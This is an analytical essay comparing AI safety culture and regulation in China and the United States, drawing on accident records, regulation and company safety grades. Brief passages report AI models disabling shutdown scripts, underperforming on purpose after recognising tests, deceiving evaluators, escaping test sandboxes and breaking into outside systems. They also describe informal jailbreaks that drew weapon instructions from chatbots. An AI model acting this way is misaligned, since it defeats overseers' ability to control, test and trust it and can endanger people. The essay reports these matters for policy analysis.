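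Even the remaining gap depends on the type of mining and on what the deaths are divided by. Underground mining is more dangerous than surface mining, and it accounted for 38% of American output in 2021. In China, 81% of capacity is underground, according to *Variance Analysis in China’s Coal Mine Accident Studies Based on Data Mining*. Measured by deaths per miner, Chinese coal mining may have been slightly safer than American coal mining in 2021. The United States lost 1.8 of every 10,000 coal miners that year. China lost about 178 in total, which would be the same rate if it had one million miners, and it has more than that.

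All of this relies on official Chinese figures. Mine owners have good reason to hide deaths, and so do local officials in provinces that tie promotion to safety quotas. Concealment has probably made the improvement look larger than it was, but it is unlikely to explain the whole trend. If the true toll had stayed at its 2002 level, more than 6,600 deaths would have to have been hidden in 2017 alone.

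On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed 82 people, more than any other Chinese mining accident since 2009 on the Associated Press list. Chen and Woo report for Reuters that the mine kept two sets of plans, one for inspectors and one that matched the tunnels. Workers had disguised the entrances to hidden areas with wire mesh and plastic sacks, sprayed with mortar to look like rock. The Chinese news organisation Caixin Global (2026) adds that coal from these areas stayed off the books, which let the company exceed its quota and avoid tax. According to Fortune (2026), the regulator had put Liushenyu on a national list of disaster-prone mines in 2024.

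The explosion fits Drexel and Kelley's account of haste and concealment very well, but it fits their account of amnesia less well. State media published the details about the false doors, and Global Times' *State Council investigation team opens public reporting channels* (2026) reported that regulators had penalised the company at least five times in five years. National investigators opened a hotline for tips. ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reported that by July the authorities were investigating a senior mine-safety official for corruption. Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026) attributes tighter coal supply to the safety checks that followed. Openness carried little political risk for Beijing here because the blame fell on a company and local officials. Beijing might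 be less open about a failure in a national AI project.

American mine owners have done much the same. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people, and federal investigators found that the mine's owner had kept two sets of safety records and hidden one from inspectors. A court later sent the company's former chief executive to prison for a year.

The Liushenyu mine disaster also shows that steady progress on common accidents is weak evidence about the rare disasters that matter most for AGI, in either country. In January 2026, Xinhua's *China reports decline in workplace fatalities, enhanced disaster resilience in 2025* (2026) announced that workplace deaths had fallen by 7% and that no accident in any industry had reached the most serious official class, which starts at 30 deaths. Four months later, 82 people died at Liushenyu. Similarly, in 2010,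 the managers of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig were celebrating seven years without a serious injury on the day it exploded and killed 11 workers.

### Trains, aircraft, reactors and spacecraft

Other industries give different answers.

| Industry | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger airlines | No major crash from August 2010 to March 2022, when one killed 132 people | No crash with more than three deaths from February 2009 to January 2025, when one killed 67 |
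| Nuclear power | No accident above level 1 on the seven-level international scale, according to the regulator | A level 5 accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 |
| Crewed spaceflight | No deaths in fewer than 20 flights | 14 deaths in 135 flights of the space shuttle |

China's high-speed railway became safer after the Wenzhou crash, which killed 40 people, although Drexel and Kelley say the crash had little effect on public safety. They point out that the authorities buried the wreckage, which was a disgraceful way to treat evidence. But the government's own investigators published a report that blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management. The railways reduced their top speeds, and in 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry. China has since built tens of thousands of kilometres of high-speed line without another crash on that scale.

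Chinese airlines had a string of fatal crashes in the 1990s, after which the regulator tightened its rules with American help. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the American regulator did. It has been much less willing to explain accidents, and three years after the China Eastern crash of 2022 it had still not published a final report. In 2021 the public learned of damaged fuel rods at the Taishan nuclear plant from a warning that the plant's French partner had sent to the American government. In both industries China seems better at preventing accidents than at disclosing them.

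American disasters have often followed the pattern that Drexel and Kelley regard as authoritarian, despite the country's free press and elected government. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died the next day. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus and did not mention an important piece of flight-control software in the pilots' manual. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

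Openness made more difference after the accidents by helping organisations learn from them, but organisations can still forget those lessons. A presidential commission took public testimony about *Challenger*, and Congress published Boeing employees' internal messages. But when NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, investigators found that it still had many of the habits behind the first loss. China similarly repeated mistakes after SARS.

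China's clean record in spaceflight is also less impressive than it looks. The shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights. The chance that an equally dangerous spacecraft would complete 20 flights without losing a crew is

(133/135)²⁰ ≈ 0.74.

A perfect record over so few flights is therefore very weak evidence of which programme is safer. The safety record of AGI projects would have the same problem, because there may be only a few of them and a single failure could be final.

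It isn't obvious which industry frontier AI most resembles. China had 4,495 coal mines in 2020, according to *Multi-dimensional safety risk assessment on coal mines under the profitability dilemma*, and a regulator can easily lose track of what happens in one of them. China has only a few leading AI companies, and the central government watches them closely, which makes them more like airlines than coal mines. But aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations and broadly agree on what a safe aircraft is. Nobody has an equivalent standard for AGI. The airline comparison suggests that China can enforce good rules once they exist, but it doesn't show how Chinese companies would behave before anyone knows what the rules should be.

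Together, these records give little support to the idea that China is generally careless with technology. They give more support to the narrower worry that the outside world would learn about a serious Chinese failure late or incompletely.

### What visitors hear from Chinese developers

Accounts from inside the AI industry are more direct but less systematic evidence. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and that developers follow government rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control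 of information. Misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons got little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

Graylin doesn't name the people he spoke to or say how many there were, which companies they worked for or what he asked them. He also gives no comparable account of American laboratories, where many employees may see safety as someone else's responsibility too. Some of what he heard was lobbying. Several people told him that American chip controls make Chinese laboratories cut corners, an argument that helps people who want more chips, though by making it they also admitted that corner-cutting is likely.

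Treating safety as compliance can work. Most airlines fly safely largely because regulators make them follow procedures, whatever their executives believe. But if a company does only what the law requires, its safety depends on what the law covers. Chinese AI rules concentrate on content and may not cover the hazards that matter for AGI, which is the main reason Graylin's observation would be worrying.

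Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote another part of the same report, was more impressed and saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about safety since 2025. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a system for testing models and agents throughout development, and Triolo concluded that the laboratory now treats safety as an engineering problem. A Beijing group led by Zeng Yi studies catastrophic and even existential risks. But Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release.

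The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin was mostly describing companies and Triolo mostly research institutes. If both are right, China has people who can find dangerous behaviour in a model, but they don't work at the companies that decide whether to release it. Company priorities may have changed since July. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing safety consultancy, reported in September that the AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks, and in October that ByteDance had a new safety department, though the department may have little influence.

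### Money and careers

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, offered a different explanation in October 2026. Its author, who used to live in Beijing, met talented people there who wanted to work full-time on AI safety but could find very few jobs. Some universities offer underfunded doctoral places, and a few state-backed institutions hire safety researchers, but graduates are expected to get a "real" job eventually. The author calls worrying about AI "more of a hobby" in China, whereas it can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London.

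Lack of private wealth doesn't explain this. American billionaires have nearly four times the wealth of Chinese ones ($8.4 trillion against $2.2 trillion), but American charities received about 27 times as much in 2023 ($557 billion against $21 billion). Companies gave 77% of the Chinese donations. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and most large donors choose approved causes such as education. Another law passed that year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits that once got 80–90% of their money from abroad later got that share from domestic sources.

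The article's figure for Western philanthropic spending on AI safety, $250 million to $600 million a year, is the author's own estimate, and parts of the article rely on off-the-record conversations that readers can't check. But the legal and financial obstacles are well documented, and they weaken the cultural explanation. If many Chinese graduates would work on safety but can't find anyone to pay them, a shortage of Chinese safety researchers doesn't show indifference to the danger.

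Concern about safety in China could still have little more effect on an AGI project than indifference would. State institutions employ most of the country's safety specialists, and each of the main institutions has other priorities. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, began in 2025 as a network of people who already had jobs elsewhere. Such people can do excellent technical work, but they would find it hard to challenge a project that the government wanted to succeed.

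Philanthropy is a poor measure of total safety effort because it leaves out what companies and governments spend. A Chinese company could run a large safety team without any charitable money. Independent funding mostly affects who can investigate awkward questions and criticise the companies from outside, and the American advantage in such funding looks large.

### What surveys measure

Drexel and Kelley also rely on public opinion. They cite a 28-country Ipsos survey, published in 2022, as showing that 35% of Americans and nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. Ipsos had asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Someone could agree because a translation app is worth its occasional mistakes, and still fear that an AGI would escape control. Ipsos surveyed about a thousand adults online in each of these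 two countries in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. It warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than China's population as a whole.

The difference remained in 2024, when Ipsos asked the question again and 83% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with 39% of Americans. In Edelman's 2025 Trust Barometer, 72% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. But Chinese respondents to that survey also report unusually high trust in government, business and the media. Some of the gap in attitudes to AI may therefore reflect general confidence in institutions, or reluctance to criticise them to a stranger.

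Kelley doesn't think optimism is dangerous on its own. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* (2023), she says she is concerned about what produces it, including censorship and a loose safety culture. This qualification is sensible, but it means the survey adds little to the accident record. Chinese people might also be optimistic because technology has made most of them far richer within their lifetimes.

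The opinions of the people who build AI matter more than those of the public. Drexel and Kelley say surveys suggest that engineers in American laboratories are, if anything, more safety-conscious than other Americans. They cite no matching survey of Chinese engineers, so they compare American specialists with the Chinese public. The largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%. That figure pools researchers from many countries, so it can't show whether Chinese specialists are less worried than American ones.

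### What leaders say and what they do

At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping called for greater awareness of AI risk and for AI that is safe, secure and controllable. Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke, another contributor to the report by Graylin and colleagues, notes that Xi distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones, which roughly corresponds to the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. President Trump has talked about winning the race much more prominently than he has warned about it. The Chinese government looks more cautious if judged only by what the two presidents say.

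Scientists in both countries have warned about the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to do so. That year, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, Zhang and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, joined Hinton and other Western scientists in proposing limits for all AI systems, including a ban on copying themselves without human approval.

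The clearest difference is between American and Chinese company leaders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement, while the best-known Chinese signatories were academics. Chinese executives have tended to sound more like Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the goal. Exceptions include Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, who said publicly two months later that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, although he was talking mainly about jobs.

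American executives' warnings about AI are less reassuring because those executives built it anyway. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. Elon Musk registered his own AI company in March 2023 and later that month signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

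Such people may be sincere. Someone who expects others to build AGI anyway may think it safer to build it first, as the race models would predict. Concern might also lead a company to test its models more thoroughly without slowing down much, and company disclosures can show whether it does. But stated alarm is a poor predictor of restraint. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about AI for years, but their companies paused work only after the break-ins of 2026.

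Chinese executives who say little about catastrophe may not believe it will happen, may be cautious about politics, or may be used to leaving such matters to the government. Each of these reasons would lead to different behaviour once a model did something frightening. A company that had never mentioned extinction could still delay a release if the regulator ordered it to.

The engineers who opposed the launch of *Challenger* had the right attitude and evidence but lacked the authority to stop it. A worried researcher at an American AI company may be in the same position, but could resign, find paid work at an independent organisation and speak to reporters. In her interview with Webster, Kelley said that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely manage to inform the public. A worried researcher there would also have far fewer independent organisations to work for.

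## What the two governments require of developers

A regulator might be able to stop a dangerous release even if a company's own staff can't. In China, the internet regulator has to approve a chatbot before the public can use it, and the United States has no equivalent requirement. This difference alone is not good evidence that Chinese AI is safer, because the Chinese government designed the approval process mainly to control content, and the required tests cover very little that could cause a catastrophe.

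### What a Chinese developer must do before a launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has enforced since August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers every general-purpose chatbot.

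The developer first checks its training data and tests the model, or hires a contractor to do so. It then files the results with the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials try out the model themselves before passing the application to the central CAC for a decision. An app that runs on someone else's approved model needs only a simpler registration. After launch, the provider must keep monitoring the service, handle complaints and label AI-generated content.

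A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks that developers' tests should cover. Eight involve content that violates "core socialist values" or the law, such as incitement to subversion. Nine involve discrimination, five involve commercial misconduct, seven involve violations of other people's rights, and two involve unreliable services in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard is formally a recommendation, but developers can use it to learn what the regulator expects.

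An earlier technical document, TC260-003 from 2024, shows how demanding such tests are. It required developers to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a developer couldn't pass by making the model refuse everything.

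Those pass marks are reasonable for offensive content, where a few failures do limited harm, but they would be far too low for help with a biological weapon. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the refusals. Someone who rephrases a request 20 times then succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

TC260-003 told developers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no pass mark for any of these risks.

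The approval process also comes too late to prevent some hazards. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in China, so they don't cover a model that is still in training or that a company uses only internally. An AGI could escape control or be stolen at either stage. A check at launch can't prevent accidents like those in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

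Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China also lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-weight models or track their spread, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They want a permanent centre to do both, with the strictest treatment for highly capable models that would pose a serious threat if used maliciously.

### Guidance on loss of control

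Chinese guidance covers far more hazards than the binding rules do. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024 under the CAC's direction. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that even the first version raised the possibility of a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power.

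TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much more concrete. It warns that models may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It acknowledges that users can remove the protections from an open model, and that the developer can't then repair every copy.

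American safety researchers worry about the same things, but the framework defines safety more broadly. It lists foreign export controls that disrupt China's supply of chips and software as a safety risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* notes that the framework also includes threats to ideological security and cultural diversity.

The framework is not law. In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, described it as guidance that regulators can still use to judge companies. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components still urgently needs to be put in place.

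China may add some binding rules. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says it would be the first such standard in the world. A general AI law is less certain. The government announced plans for one in 2023, and in August 2026 a Chinese diplomat was still describing research into broader legislation.

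The clearest limits on dangerous capabilities are in a draft Chinese list of export controls from 16 October 2026. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the list would ban the export of AI systems with high success rates at running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or replicating themselves. Exporters would need a licence for any model with at least two trillion parameters or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry justified the controls partly by the need to keep AI under human control. Companies already have to register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

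These controls would not stop a company from building or using the same system inside China. They might also discourage testing, because a developer that discovers its model can replicate itself would lose its foreign customers.

### Who tests Chinese models

The most active state-backed tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In November 2025 it published safety results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks.

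CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, has published embarrassing findings about the country's leading companies. However, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that it anonymises most of its results. A bad score therefore harms a developer less than it would if customers knew whose score it was.

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added categories for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of them. CAICT invited companies to sign up for assessments in June and July, with certificates to follow, and a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part. In its 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control medium-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. *China works on AI safety benchmark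 as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the industry ministry's own benchmark project addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

Zhang Linghan, a Beijing professor who heads a research institute on AI governance, confirms that the law doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, she said the regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". American critics often say that their own system also depends mainly on researchers' ethics and reporting.

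The China AI Safety and Development Association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). As of June 2025, it did not test frontier models or impose requirements on developers, although some of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ran their own tests. The association may still matter because its leaders include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, but advising the government is a weaker safeguard than having the power to inspect models.

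### State laws and federal promises in the United States

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems in mid-2026, and the binding rules for frontier developers came from the states. A December 2025 executive order sought to curb state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues write that overriding the state rules for frontier developers would generally take an act of Congress.

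California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must report safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

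Unlike the Chinese Interim Measures, California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, and large developers must regularly send summaries of the risks from that use to the state. But each company writes its own safety framework and chooses its own risk thresholds. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a leading AI company.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its main provisions are not yet in force as of December 2026. WXXI News reported that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028.

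The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give it up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a launch.

CAISI, the government body with the most experience of such testing, is struggling. An Associated Press (AP) investigation, published by Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, found that the centre, now renamed CAISSI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In April it hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials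 told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear its findings could be altered or suppressed to suit the industry.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, internal safety teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the teams and auditors should be in place by the end of December and the committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then hold a careless developer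 to those promises after an accident.

Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape control, and CBS News quoted him in September as saying the country is "not going to be putting on brakes". A company that misses the accord's deadlines therefore has little reason to expect the White House to act against it.

### Four questions for each system

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
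| Must developers test for dangerous capabilities? | No specific duty; the required tests mostly cover content | In California, large developers must assess catastrophic risks, but they choose the methods |
| Must they publish the results? | No; they file them with the regulator | In California, yes, in summary |
| Can the state stop a launch? | Yes, for public services in China | The June 2026 order gives federal officials no such power |
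| Has it done so? | Yes, over content and registration | The pauses of 2026 were the companies' own decisions |

Neither country requires a developer to pass a government test of whether its model could help to make a biological weapon or escape control. The American system is clearly better on public disclosure, at least for companies covered by California's law, because outsiders can read a developer's safety framework and accuse the developer of breaking it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not publish what developers tell it.

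The power to stop a launch is China's clearest advantage, and the CAC has used it. Baidu and its rivals could not open their chatbots to the general public until the first approvals at the end of August 2023. In a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products. The Financial Times reported the same year that the CAC was holding up AI features Apple had developed with Alibaba, apparently because of the trade dispute with the United States. Officials did not have to recognise a dangerous frontier model or resist a company that the government wanted to succeed in any of these cases.

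American regulators can sometimes act after harm occurs. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Such remedies are of little use against a disaster that can't be undone.

### Whether a powerful state can impose safety quickly

The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) expresses the hopeful view of China. If Chinese leaders became convinced that a model was dangerous, they could act without waiting for a new law or winning over a divided legislature. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, they stopped the financial company Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the largest in history. Hardly anyone doubts that they could stop an AI company too.

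Chinese authorities can also respond quickly to new technology. When OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents operate a user's computer, spread rapidly through China in early 2026, the industry ministry issued its first security warning on 5 February. By April the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security had published advice, and TC260 had drafted a guide to safe installation and use. But *AI Safety in China* describes a response made up mostly of warnings, guidance and tests rather than new obligations.

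A government order to make AGI safe works only if officials know what to require. The CAC can tell a company to block a phrase and check the result in minutes, but nobody in either country can reliably check whether an AGI is deceiving its evaluators. Officials would also need to learn about any problem in time. A developer that fears punishment has a reason to hide bad results, as the owners of the Liushenyu mine did, and China has fewer independent researchers who might expose it.

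The government might also choose not to give the order. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* notes that Beijing has set a target of 70% AI penetration across society and the economy within two years. It argues that provincial governments have often ignored safety and environmental rules to meet such targets. Zhou Hui, a prominent legal scholar, complains that China's AI rules are fragmented and weakly implemented. He wants the cabinet to have explicit legal power to suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. His proposal suggests that informal control is less dependable than outsiders assume.

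I think the most important objection is that a government strong enough to impose caution could also impose haste. Suppose that strict state control leads to a 5% risk of catastrophe if the leaders insist on safety and a 40% risk if they insist on speed, while a country with weak control faces a 20% risk either way. If *p* is the chance that the leaders choose safety, strict control is better only when

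5*p* + 40(1 − *p*) < 20, which means *p* > 0.57.

These numbers are invented, but they show why state capacity doesn't settle the comparison. Someone who trusts Xi Jinping's statements about keeping AI under human control will set *p* high, and someone who expects economic and military goals to take priority will set it low. In the United States, California can keep its law even while the President opposes restrictions on AI. This limits the damage from a bad decision in Washington but also makes a good one harder to carry out.

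The United States can still act quickly in an emergency. On 11 September 2001, federal officials ordered thousands of aircraft to land, and within a few hours the skies were almost empty. This was possible because Congress had created an aviation regulator decades earlier, with clear authority and staff who knew the industry. CAISI has no comparable authority over AI developers, and it currently lacks a permanent director.

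### Why heavy regulation has not produced robust models

Critics of China draw the opposite lesson from the same rules. In late 2025, staff at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, tried simple jailbreaks on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and say they easily obtained accurate instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives. OpenAI had long since blocked the same trick, and it closed their accounts after they tried one of the prompts. The staff ask why a country so fixated on AI regulation trails one with little or none.

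These were informal tests of a few models, but the results have a fairly simple explanation. The CAC tests for the 31 risks in the standard, so developers prepare for those, and Chinese chatbots are very good at avoiding forbidden political subjects. Failures on risks the CAC doesn't test for are not evidence that regulation can't make AI models safe.

What the rules require developers to do matters as well as which risks they cover. A developer can satisfy the CAC partly with blocked keywords and filters around its own service, which do not apply to downloaded copies of the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. If retraining can remove even the protections Beijing cares about most, adding biological weapons to the list of 31 risks would make Chinese chatbots safer but do little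 to make downloaded copies safer.

The comparison also does not show that light regulation makes models safer. American companies had other reasons to block dangerous answers, including lawsuits, corporate customers and the concerns of their own staff, and most of them kept their best models closed. A comparison of only two countries cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of open release and a capability lag.

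Chinese safeguards may also be improving without a change in the law. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, reported large safety gains in DeepSeek's version 4.1, with results close to those of leading closed models in several areas (Global Times, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). Fangcun also found that the model sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following restrictions. Both findings need independent confirmation, because Fangcun has a commercial interest in drawing attention to safety problems and Global Times, a state newspaper, has an interest in showing progress.

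## What companies disclose and how they are graded

The CAC doesn't publish what developers file with it, so outsiders have to judge Chinese companies mostly by what the companies publish themselves. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed such comparison of Chinese and American companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. American companies score higher on average, mainly because three of them publish much more about their safety work than any other company.

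### How the institute grades companies

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from narrow ones, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report safety flaws in its models, to broad ones, such as whether it has a credible strategy for managing the catastrophic risks of AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the staff used company documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

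Seven specialists, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Beijing's Zeng Yi, then graded the companies. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well, against absolute standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, then averaged the grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

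| Company | Country | Summer 2026 score | Winter 2025 grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | United States | 0.65 | D | No |
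| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one. The two exceptions are xAI's pairings with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Scores among the American companies differ by up to 2.01 points, almost twice the gap between the national averages.

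Most of the gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI average just under 1.0, only about a quarter of a point above the Chinese average, and the French company Mistral scored lower than any Chinese company. The grades therefore suggest that the top three companies do a good deal more on safety than everyone else, or at least publish more, not that American companies in general are careful.

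Those three are also among the American companies most likely to build AGI, so for this purpose the national averages probably understate the difference. The three average 2.32, compared with 0.88 for the highest-scoring Chinese company. But the institute didn't grade Moonshot or ByteDance, so the Index doesn't show how the Chinese companies most likely to build AGI would score.

Rankings can also change quickly. In the Winter 2025 edition, xAI was fourth and Meta sixth. By the summer, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh, after xAI did not answer the survey for the first time and users of its chatbot Grok reportedly made sexual images of children. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F over the same period. One company's bad half-year can greatly change an average of three or five companies.

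Small differences in score mean very little. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. If one of the seven reviewers marked a company a full letter lower in every domain, its overall score would fall by at least 0.14, and by more if fewer reviewers graded some domains. Alibaba Cloud is only 0.22 ahead of xAI, so two reviewers marking Alibaba Cloud that much lower could have reversed their order.

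### Where the gap comes from

The domain grades are more informative than the overall scores. The averages below are rough and slightly low, because companies' overall scores are higher than their letter grades imply.

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
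| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

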